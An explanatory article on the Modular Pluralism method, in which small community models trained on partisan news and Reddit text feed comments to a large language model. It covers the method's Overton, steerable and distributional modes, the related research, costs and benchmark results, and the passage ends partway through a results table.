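# Modular Pluralism: aligning one large language model with many communities through smaller community models

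## Three goals for a model whose users disagree

Modular Pluralism is a method for making a large language model's answers reflect many communities instead of one. Before the large model (the main model) writes the final answer, it receives short comments on the question from several small models. Each of these community models has had extra training on text from one source, such as left-leaning news or right-leaning social media. Shangbin Feng, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, released *Modular Pluralism* as a preprint in June 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They built the method to meet three goals that some of them had set out in February 2024.

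### How pooled preferences narrow a model

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This produces the unaligned version, or base model, which continues text well but follows requests unreliably. The developers then produce the aligned version by training the base model on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. For example, Meta's Llama 2 is a base model, and Llama 2 Chat is its aligned version. "Aligned" here means that a model has been through this second stage, whether or not its values are good.

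The second stage often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, and the developers pool all their judgements to train a separate reward model, which learns to give each answer a single score that reflects the raters' preferences. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

Take a question that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use as their illustration: should the city expand car-free streets? Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. RLHF's usual objective has a known best solution, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write in this form:

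π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors reward. Say the base model gives the three positions equal probability, and each position's reward is the logarithm of its support, as in a standard statistical model of choice. With β = 1, the trained model's answers split 50/30/20, like the city. With β = 5, they split roughly 92/7/1, so training has removed nearly all of the disagreement from the answers even though the reward still reflects it.

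Such a model is trained on a reward averaged over people and learns to give whichever answer scores best on that average, so it is a little misleading to say that it learns an average view. The answer might be the majority's position or a compromise acceptable to everyone, but under strong training the model will give the same position nearly every time.

### The roadmap's definitions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this procedure treats differences between people as noise, when those differences are information. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

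Overton pluralism borrows a term from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The authors call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to question x, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). A single reply can meet this definition by presenting every answer in the set, so a reply about car-free streets would explain all three positions. However, somebody has to decide which answers belong in the window, and deciding badly produces false balance. The authors suggest that a reply could also state how much support each position has, though they add that current models do this poorly.

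Steerable pluralism starts from a set A of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question x and an attribute a in A, the model's answer M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. If a resident asks for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, the model should reason from that priority throughout. Developers must decide which attributes to allow, and a broad attribute such as a nationality makes stereotyped answers more likely.

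Distributional pluralism needs a reference population G. The model must be as likely to give each answer as G is:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

If researchers ask such a model the streets question a thousand times, about 500 replies will favour broad expansion, 300 expansion with exemptions and 200 the present arrangement. A single reply can't show these proportions, so researchers usually estimate them from the probabilities that a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. The goal suits someone piloting a survey or simulating a population. However, a model that meets it will express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent.

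One answer cannot meet all three goals. A model that lays out all three positions gives much the same reply every time, so its distribution of answers has a single peak and doesn't reproduce the city's three. A model that matches the city's distribution gives each resident one position and leaves out the other two. Neither model gives the person who asked about limited mobility what they asked for. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to meet all three goals. Modular Pluralism handles this conflict with a separate procedure for each goal, so a developer or user has to pick the goal before the system can answer.

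Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that steering a model to each user's values may create personal echo chambers. Choosing a goal also does not settle whose opinions count. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the combined population's 50% exactly, but it is badly wrong about both groups.

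### Does alignment lose views or gather them?

The roadmap's authors also put forward a hypothesis: current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism. Their theoretical reason is that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing answers in the proportions in which people wrote them, and the later training has no such property. To test it, they compared unaligned and aligned versions on multiple-choice questions from two sources: GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national opinion surveys (741 questions that people in both Japan and the United States had answered), and a personality inventory of 120 items. They measured the gap between a model's answers and people's with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They also shuffled the answer labels at random, which keeps a distribution's spread but destroys its content. The distances from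 American respondents were:

| Model | Unaligned | Aligned | Unaligned, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

For scale, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26. The aligned version was further from people in every opinion-survey comparison, including those for Japan and Germany. The study's only exception was GPT-3 on the personality items, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but it was unclear whether the two OpenAI models were really a before-and-after pair.

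The last column shows that, for both Llama 2 models and for Gemma, an unaligned model with scrambled answers is closer to Americans than the aligned model with its answers intact. Much of the gap therefore comes from how sharply aligned models concentrate on one or two options, rather than from which options they favour. The choice of options still matters, since shuffling made the unaligned models worse too, but a low distance on this measure partly reflects how spread out a model's answers are.

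In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Eunsol Choi (not Yejin Choi, the roadmap's senior author) and Durrett (2024) accepted that a model's repeated answers become more alike after alignment and asked whether anything useful was lost. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat version's averaged 412. For the open-ended questions, they drew five base-model answers for each aligned one and had GPT-4 grade how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the aligned answer covered. The content missing from the aligned answers tended to be unhelpful.

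They then sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model answered "both" much more often. They concluded that alignment filters out poor material and combines the remaining views into one longer answer, so a model loses distributional pluralism and gains Overton pluralism.

This contradicts the roadmap less than it seems to, because both papers find that the distribution narrows. The new claim is that the views remain within each answer, but the test of that claim was lenient because a yes-or-no question has only two sides to cover. The study also used small models and English questions, and its analysis explicitly excludes views absent from the base model.

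Later work has tested the two halves of the argument separately, and it supports the claim that instruction tuning makes a model worse at matching a target distribution. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, six of them drawn from human responses. The tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was a task involving random draws from an urn.

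Language models' replies tend to cover more than one viewpoint, but far from all of them. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their own views on contested questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well the replies of eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On gun control they found six distinct viewpoints. Across 60 questions the models, all from early 2025 or before, covered 0.39 of the viewpoints on average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, so the replies covered the equivalent of a little over two. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure only to 0.687. The study included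 no base models, so it cannot show how much alignment added to this coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that coverage falls once the user has revealed a belief.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity was lost through filtering out poor material in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage. On tasks with checkable answers, they could separate the removal of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones. Narrowing accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on a test of following formatting instructions and 38% on a set of programming problems, and filtering accounted for the rest. Nobody can make the same split for opinions, because they have no answer key.

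The recent evidence against Lake and colleagues looks strongest on steerability, which they did not examine. In *Spectrum Tuning*, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt in 35 comparisons and raised it in 7. Dierking and colleagues trained three models toward one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group, and then told them to answer from the other side. The further the training went, the more often the models gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and a short round of training on that skill alone restored much of what they had lost. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial models.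 It still matters for Modular Pluralism, because an aligned main model has to write faithfully from comments whose outlook its own training may have disfavoured.

### What the method took from the roadmap

Modular Pluralism adopts the roadmap's three goals unchanged, and the two papers share several authors, including Sorensen, Jillian Fisher and Yejin Choi. It also follows some of the roadmap's practical suggestions, such as merging several answers or training on more text from the population in question. The roadmap also proposed three kinds of benchmark, which Modular Pluralism follows only in part.

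A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. It ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, unless someone states openly how to weigh the objectives. *Modular Pluralism* comes closest to this, with six tasks, two for each goal, whose scores it never merges. But all six tasks measure pluralism. The roadmap's example of objectives in tension is helpfulness and harmlessness, and without a measure of either, readers can't tell whether a gain in pluralism made the model less helpful or less harmless.

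A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can shift between weightings of its objectives on request. Each weighting is a function f, such as 0.7 × access + 0.3 × air quality, and the model steered to f should score at least as well on f as it does when steered to any other weighting. Modular Pluralism tests steering toward one value or one demographic attribute at a time. The roadmap allows f to be a single objective, so these tests cover the simplest case but not trade-offs between objectives.

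A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen jury separately, as a function j_i that scores answers, and combines the scores with an explicit welfare function. The roadmap offers a family of them:

w_α = ( (1/n) · Σ j_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the score of the worst-off juror. Suppose three residents score one streets policy 9, 5 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first policy has the higher average (5 against 4.7), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 1). Either way the jury ends up with a single policy, which is why *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls "jury pluralism" a poor name, since the output need not be plural even though it draws on many people's preferences. Modular Pluralism has no such jury. Its human evaluation had five annotators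 judge which of two responses better reflected pluralistic values, and did not model what each annotator wanted from an answer.

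## How the system is built and run

Modular Pluralism trains the community models once, before anyone asks a question. The main model stays as its developer released it, and the community models influence it only through the text they write.

### Training the community models

The researchers started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). They trained six copies of it, three on news and three on posts from the discussion site Reddit. In each group, one copy was trained on left-leaning text, one on centrist text and one on right-leaning text. The researchers trained each copy to predict the next word of its text, as in pretraining, which shifted its output toward the wording, topics and opinions of its source. They did not give the copies descriptions of the communities' beliefs or train them on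 ratings of their answers.

To keep this cheap, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d and k. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Some matrices in GPT-3 measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 when r = 4. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the file for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The six community models can likewise share one stored copy of Mistral,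 and a seventh would need only one more small file.

Training made a single pass through the text in blocks of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), 64 blocks at a time, with a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight decay of 0.01, 16-bit precision and LoRA's default settings. The body of *Modular Pluralism* lists version 0.2 of the Mistral checkpoint, but the appendix lists version 0.1, so anyone repeating the work should check which one the released code uses.

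### Where the design came from

The idea that a model trained on a community's text can stand in for that community goes back at least to *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a separate program scored how positive the completions were. The researchers used these scores to predict which party felt warmer toward each of 30 public figures and groups, and about 29 of the 30 predictions matched a national survey.

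That was a fairly easy test. Guessing "Democrats" every time would have got 21 right, and simply scoring the real tweets that mentioned each surname or group got 28. About two-thirds of the completions also appeared word for word in the training tweets, so the models were largely repeating their sources.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled the six bodies of text for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. For news, they used articles sorted by ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning. For Reddit, they used existing lists of left- and right-leaning forums and filled the centrist category with forums not about politics. A classifier removed potentially hateful content. Each Reddit collection held roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts.

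They trained two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each collection and then gave the models a political questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift in the liberal direction, but most shifts were small. Training on more text and for more passes did not push the scores to the extremes. The team also combined the partisan models' votes on whether a text was hate speech or misinformation, and the combined vote did better than the best single model.

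Modular Pluralism trained its models more lightly than the earlier work did, with a learning rate one-twentieth as high and a single pass through the data instead of up to 20. The comparison is rough because Mistral is a much larger model and LoRA is a different training method. Still, the six copies may not have moved far from the original Mistral or from one another. None of the paper's six tasks tests a community model on its own.

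In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed two ways to connect small models to a large one that only its developer can retrain. They trained 25 small models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on a different source of knowledge. In the first arrangement, every small model generates background text, filters check it for relevance, length and accuracy, and the text that passes is added to the large model's prompt. In the second, the large model determines whether to consult a small model and selects one, in one version from a list of descriptions. The first arrangement roughly became Modular Pluralism's Overton mode, and the second resembles the mixture-of-experts baseline in its experiments. Modular Pluralism dropped the filters, so false or irrelevant comments reach the main model unchecked.

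### From comments to an answer

In the paper's notation, a community model cᵢ receives a question q and writes a comment mᵢ = cᵢ(q). The next step depends on the goal.

In Overton mode, the main model receives the question and all k comments and writes one answer:

response = LLM(q | {m₁, …, m_k})

The main model's prompt is "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." It contains no instruction to be balanced or to include every comment, although the researchers intend the output to be a faithful summary.

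*Modular Pluralism* prints a complete example about taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The six comments make these points:

- The owners of a private platform may remove what they like.
- The site helped launch the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but others value it as a place for free speech, and "there is a valid debate here".
- Only the company hosting the site could shut it down. Doing so would violate free speech, and users would find other ways to continue.
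- Removal could make the internet safer, or it could backfire by pushing users to more hidden places.
- Police and companies should act against hate speech on the site, and online communities can help, but laws against it may infringe the First Amendment.
- The site has done some good, such as crowdsourcing help in natural disasters, as well as harm. The proper authorities should decide by established legal procedures.

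The main model's answer first describes removal as a possible "positive step" against harmful content. It then discusses free speech and the First Amendment, censorship on other platforms, the discretion of private companies and the risk of backfiring. Most of these points also appear in the comments. The answer omits the comments' material on disaster relief, the conspiracy theory, legal procedures and the role of online communities, and adds warnings about inconsistent moderation and growing polarization.

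The answer also broadened a point from the fifth comment. The comment correctly applied the First Amendment to laws, because the amendment restrains the government. The answer applies it to any takedown of the site, including one by a private host.

The comments are surprisingly alike in tone. The paper does not label them by community, and it would be hard to guess which one came from right-leaning Reddit. Several weigh both sides as a chatbot would, possibly because the starting checkpoint had learned to follow instructions before it was trained on any community's text. This is only one example, but it gives some reason to doubt that light training produced six distinct voices.

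In steerable mode, the user names an attribute a, such as a value or a political affiliation. All the community models comment as before, and the main model picks one comment and then answers from it:

m = select({m₁, …, m_k} | LLM, q, a)

response = LLM(q | m, a)

The prompt for the first step uses the wording "Which of the following comments best reflect" the attribute. For someone who puts free speech first, the third comment on 4chan would be a natural choice. The paper's overview diagram shows a steered answer to the same question that gives only the case for removal. The main model can select only from what the pool has written, so a user who asks for a Buddhist perspective gets whichever of six political comments seems closest. Because the main model also receives the attribute when it writes the answer, it can fill in what the comments lack from its own training, and then little of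 the answer comes from any community.

In distributional mode, the main model doesn't write an answer. It reads one comment at a time and each time assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, which gives one distribution dᵢ per community. The system then takes a weighted average:

dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ)

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Suppose there are three communities and two options, yes and no. The main model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after reading the first community's comment, 0.3 after the second and 0.5 after the third. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 0.53 for "yes" and 0.47 for "no". If the weights instead match the communities' shares of the population, 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the probability of "no" is 0.41.

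In this example, the probability of "yes" stays between 0.3 and 0.8 whatever the weights. To match a real population in which 90% would say yes, the developer needs different communities or a main model that responds differently to their comments.

Averaging by itself also spreads probability across the answers. If one comment makes the main model 95% sure of "yes" and another makes it 95% sure of "no", the average is an even split. That is the right result for an evenly divided population, but comments that swayed the model at random could also produce it.

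The weights are meant to represent population shares, and the paper gives the example of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. The experiments instead weighted every community model equally by default, regardless of which country's opinions the system was meant to match. Realistic weights would have been hard to find for this pool, because nobody knows what fraction of a country "left-leaning Reddit" represents, and many of the same people also read the news.

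### Access and cost

One of Modular Pluralism's main attractions is that a developer can use it with a main model whose weights are secret. The Overton and steerable modes need only an interface that accepts and returns text. The community models can be of any type, since they don't have to share a vocabulary or internal structure with the main model, but whoever trains them needs access to their weights.

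Distributional mode also requires the main model's probability for each answer option. Not every provider may return these, so a developer has to check the particular model before relying on this mode. If the probabilities are unavailable, the developer could ask the main model the question many times and count the answers. Asking 100 times per comment would estimate each probability with a standard error of at most five percentage points, but it would take 600 calls per question for a pool of six community models.

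*Modular Pluralism* estimates that six community models add 10.4% to the computation of a model like GPT-4. GPT-4's size is not public, so the researchers used the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3 model instead:

6 × 7 / 405 = 10.4%

Modular Pluralism estimates the extra computation for steerable mode at 7/405, or 1.7%, because only the best-fitting community model has to run. But in the procedure it describes, the main model chooses among comments from all six community models, so all six have to run and the estimate should again be 10.4%. A developer could reduce this to 1.7% by having the main model choose a community from its description before any comments are written, but the system would then closely resemble the mixture-of-experts baseline that the researchers set out to beat.

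Even the 10.4% figure is probably far too low for Overton mode, because it leaves out the main model's work in reading the comments. With a question of 50 tokens, an answer of 250 and six comments of 200 each, the main model would process 300 tokens on its own and 1,500 with the comments. A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the smaller community models add the equivalent of only about 26 more tokens. The total is around five times the original computation, and nearly all of the increase comes from the main model reading the comments. Longer answers or shorter comments would lower the ratio. Users would not wait five times as long, since a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one by one. In distributional mode, the main model processes the question six times, once with each comment.

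Whether the community models count as small also depends on the main model. One of the two main models in the paper's central results is Llama 2 13B, and the six community models together have more than three times as many parameters. The researchers acknowledge that the method takes more compute than prompting and suggest trying smaller community models in future work.

### Whom does a community model speak for?

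In Modular Pluralism, whoever picks the training text strongly influences which views an answer will include, and the categories are cruder than their names suggest. Journalists write the news articles, and their readers may disagree with them. The "centrist" Reddit model learned from non-political forums, whose users are not necessarily political moderates. The sources are also mostly American or Western. To address this, the researchers added models trained on text about other cultures. They say they reused existing collections because gathering text from communities at scale is hard, and that anyone can plug in a better community model.

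*CommunityLM* shows how narrow a precisely defined "community" can be. Jiang and colleagues counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Only 24% of about 1.07 million active American users met either definition, so the models learned only from committed partisans. Jiang and colleagues responded to the concern that such models erase individual voices by saying that a model is a starting point for understanding a community, not a substitute for engaging with its members. They also argued that simpler automatic methods make more mistakes and are therefore less fair.

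Most people belong to several communities at once. The views of a conservative Muslim nurse in a big city may not match a comment from a model trained on right-leaning news, or an average of that comment and five others. Covering every combination of three political leanings, five religions and four regions would take 60 models, each with less text to learn from. *Modular Pluralism* mentions overlapping communities as a challenge but offers no method for handling them.

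The pool is open to new communities, which lets neglected ones join but would also let hateful ones join. The researchers acknowledge this and advise whoever deploys the system to make sure that nobody has engineered its community models for malicious purposes. This is sensible advice, but nothing in the system enforces it. It also covers only the clearest cases, because a model can learn contempt for a group from ordinary partisan text that nobody wrote or collected with malice. The hate-speech filter on the original six collections gives some protection, but it also means the models represent a cleaned-up version of their communities.

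The researchers also warn that a badly chosen pool could reinforce stereotypes. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They told four general-purpose models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of 16 demographic groups in America and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some writing as members of a group and others imitating a group they did not belong to.

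For several groups, the models sounded more like the imitators. This held in 18 of 24 statistical comparisons when the question was what life is like for a person with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made it incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

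Wang and colleagues tested general-purpose models with an identity in the prompt, not models trained on a community's own text, and they make no claim about training data that links text to its authors' identities. Their explanations still help in judging Modular Pluralism. They say the outsider's tone arises because online text rarely comes with its author's identity, so a model learns about a group largely from what others write about it. Training on a community's own posts should reduce that problem, at least where the posters are members. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely next word, and the community models were trained the same way.

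The design further narrows the range of views represented from each community, because a community model generates one comment per question however much the community's members disagree. A developer could generate several comments with each model, but the main model would then have even more text to process.

The final answer can hide the differences that remain. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, warn that a chatbot may reduce a pluralistic model's output to a single voice, and they propose showing users several voices side by side. For example, a reader of the answer about 4chan can't tell which community raised which point, or that any community was involved.

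## How it is tested and what its authors found

The researchers tested Modular Pluralism with six main models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They ran an aligned and an unaligned version of each, using OpenAI's davinci-002 in place of an unaligned ChatGPT. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the methods. The researchers released their code, which later studies such as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) have rerun.

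The researchers compared Modular Pluralism with three baselines. The plain baseline is the main model with no added instruction. The prompting baseline adds the sentence "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives". In the mixture-of-experts baseline, the main model picks one community model based on its description and reads only that model's comment.

### The datasets and tasks

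The six tasks draw on four datasets. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 31,000 situations written by people, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, explained why each matters, and labelled whether each supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data and unanimously approved 91% of the listed items and 87% of the labels. GPT-4 therefore wrote the reference answers for two of the six tasks. It was also a judge in a third.

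*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions from American polls and records how 60 demographic groups answered them. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions and was also used in the roadmap.

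The fourth dataset, MoralChoice, comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Each scenario offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is plainly right, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios have no agreed answer. In one, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

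| Goal | Dataset and sample | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Value Kaleidoscope, 3,132 situations | Comments on a situation | Value coverage |
| Overton | 100 pairs of answers for people, 600 for GPT-4 | Comments on a situation | How often judges prefer its answer |
| Steerable | Value Kaleidoscope, 21,840 pairs of value and situation | Decides whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or either | Accuracy |
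| Steerable | OpinionQA, 22,378 items | Answers as a member of a given group | Matches with the group's most common answer |
| Distributional | MoralChoice | Gives each action a probability | Distance from (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5) |
| Distributional | GlobalOpinionQA, 28,763 items | Answers as someone from a given country | Distance from the country's answers |

*Modular Pluralism* calls the items in the two survey samples "questions", but the samples contain far more items than either dataset has questions. The researchers probably counted each pairing of a question with a group or country as a separate item.

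### Covering the range of views

Value coverage relies on a language-inference model, a program that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For an answer with sentences s₁, …, sₙ and a value whose explanation is e:

covered(e) = 1 if at least one sᵢ entails e, and 0 otherwise

The researchers average this over the values listed for a situation and then over all situations. Suppose the list for the lie to a friend contains only honesty and the friend's well-being, and the explanation for honesty is that it may be better to tell the truth even if it hurts. An answer with the sentence "Your friend deserves the truth, however painful" would probably cover honesty. If it does, but none of its sentences entails the explanation for the friend's well-being, its coverage is 0.5. If the answer to a second situation covers one of four values, the overall score is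 (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375. The measure is strict because a single sentence has to entail the whole explanation, but it favours longer answers because every extra sentence is another chance of a match.

Value coverage for the aligned versions, in percent, was:

| Main model | Plain | Prompting | Mixture of experts | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
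| Llama 2 13B | 17.1 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3 | 31.1 | 25.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 37.6 |
| ChatGPT | 19.3 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 29.0 |

The paper's headline gains over the strongest baseline are relative increases of 27.8% for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% for ChatGPT, or 6.4 and 9.7 percentage points. For Llama 2 13B, that baseline was the unaligned mixture of experts, at 23.0%. The method improved on the plain baseline for every aligned model except the smallest Llama 2, but even at its best it covered less than two-fifths of the listed values.

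Prompting did badly on the paper's two main models, and the researchers blame rigid answers of the form "on one hand … on the other". On Llama 3, however, the one-sentence prompt produced more than half as much gain as the six community models. On unaligned Gemma it beat them, 28.7% to 26.7%.

The researchers rescored ChatGPT's answers with a second inference model. Modular Pluralism again scored well above the plain baseline, with 55% coverage for aligned ChatGPT against 25%. The ranking of methods therefore looks fairly robust, but the absolute scores don't, since the same method scored only 29% with the first inference model. The unaligned version also scored higher (65%) than the aligned one under the second inference model, but lower under the first. This weakens the researchers' explanation that aligned models do better at this task because they follow instructions and summarize well.

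Five annotators compared pairs of ChatGPT answers. They preferred Modular Pluralism to the prompting baseline in 62.9% of cases and the baseline in 17.1%, a margin of 45.8 points. GPT-4, as a judge, preferred Modular Pluralism by 46.0% to 29.5%, a margin of 16.5 points. The caption of the paper's chart swaps these two margins, but the bars agree with the text. The human sample was small, and its percentages fit 22 wins, 7 ties and 6 losses. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

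Prompting was the hardest baseline to beat, whether people or GPT-4 judged the responses. Against the other two baselines, Modular Pluralism won at least two-thirds of the comparisons judged by people and more than four-fifths of those judged by GPT-4. Prompting had scored below the plain baseline for the same model on value coverage, so that measure probably misses something that readers count as pluralism.

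### Answering from a requested perspective

On Value Kaleidoscope, aligned ChatGPT with Modular Pluralism chose correctly between "support", "oppose" and "either" 73.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% for prompting and 60.0% for the plain baseline. When the researchers left out the "either" cases and asked only for "support" or "oppose", the method scored 85.5% and prompting 85.1%. So for ChatGPT, nearly all of the advantage over prompting depends on having "either" as a possible answer, and the community models barely helped it tell "support" from "oppose".

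The gains for aligned Llama 2 13B were much larger, from 21.0% for the plain baseline to 52.2%, but the baseline was well below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. On the two-label version, the plain baseline's accuracy averaged over the two labels was 51.5%, about what a model would get by always giving the same label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting a weak model to do the task at all.

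Modular Pluralism sometimes scored lower than the methods it was compared with. With unaligned Gemma 7B, it came last on the three-label task, at 39.8% against 43.3% for the plain baseline. With unaligned Llama 3 8B, it scored a point lower than the mixture of experts.

On OpinionQA, the method matched a group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with aligned ChatGPT, compared with 53.1% for the best baseline, and 50.8% compared with 45.6% with aligned Llama 2 13B. The researchers link the largest relative gain, for political party (12.8%, compared with 8.9% overall), to the political sources of the community models. This is plausible, but the gain for political ideology should then also have been large, and by the same calculation it was only about 6%.

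The prompting baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers added a line naming the group to the prompts for both Modular Pluralism and the prompting baseline. But the baseline prompt apparently also kept its general instruction to reflect diverse perspectives, which is odd when the model is supposed to represent one group. With ChatGPT, the prompting baseline scored 48.9%, below the plain baseline, which apparently had no information about the group. A prompt that only named the group would have been a fairer baseline.

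The score also does not reflect how divided a group is. If 51% of a group choose one answer and 49% another, a model gets full credit for the first and none for the second. Santurkar and colleagues instead compared whole distributions of answers, and they advised against treating their dataset as a benchmark to optimize.

### Matching a spread of answers

To compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q, one first averages them into M = (P + Q) / 2 and then measures how far each is from M:

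D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

With logarithms in base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If 60% of people in a survey say yes and 40% say no, the pooled answer from the earlier example with three communities, (0.53, 0.47), is about 0.06 from the survey. An overconfident model at (0.95, 0.05) is about 0.37 away, even though yes is also its more likely answer.

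An uninformed answer of (0.5, 0.5) would get 0.09, nearly as good as the pooled answer. This strengthens the earlier objection that averaging alone flattens a model's answers, whatever the comments contain. Real survey questions have the same problem. When Durmus and colleagues asked an aligned model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among Americans, 41.2% chose that answer, so a probability of 50% would have been much closer.

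MoralChoice offers some protection against this, because flattening should hurt in the low-ambiguity scenarios, where the target is (1, 0). The distances for three aligned models, from the plain baseline to Modular Pluralism, were:

| Main model | Low ambiguity | High ambiguity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.586 → 0.209 | 0.289 → 0.229 | 0.438 → 0.219 |
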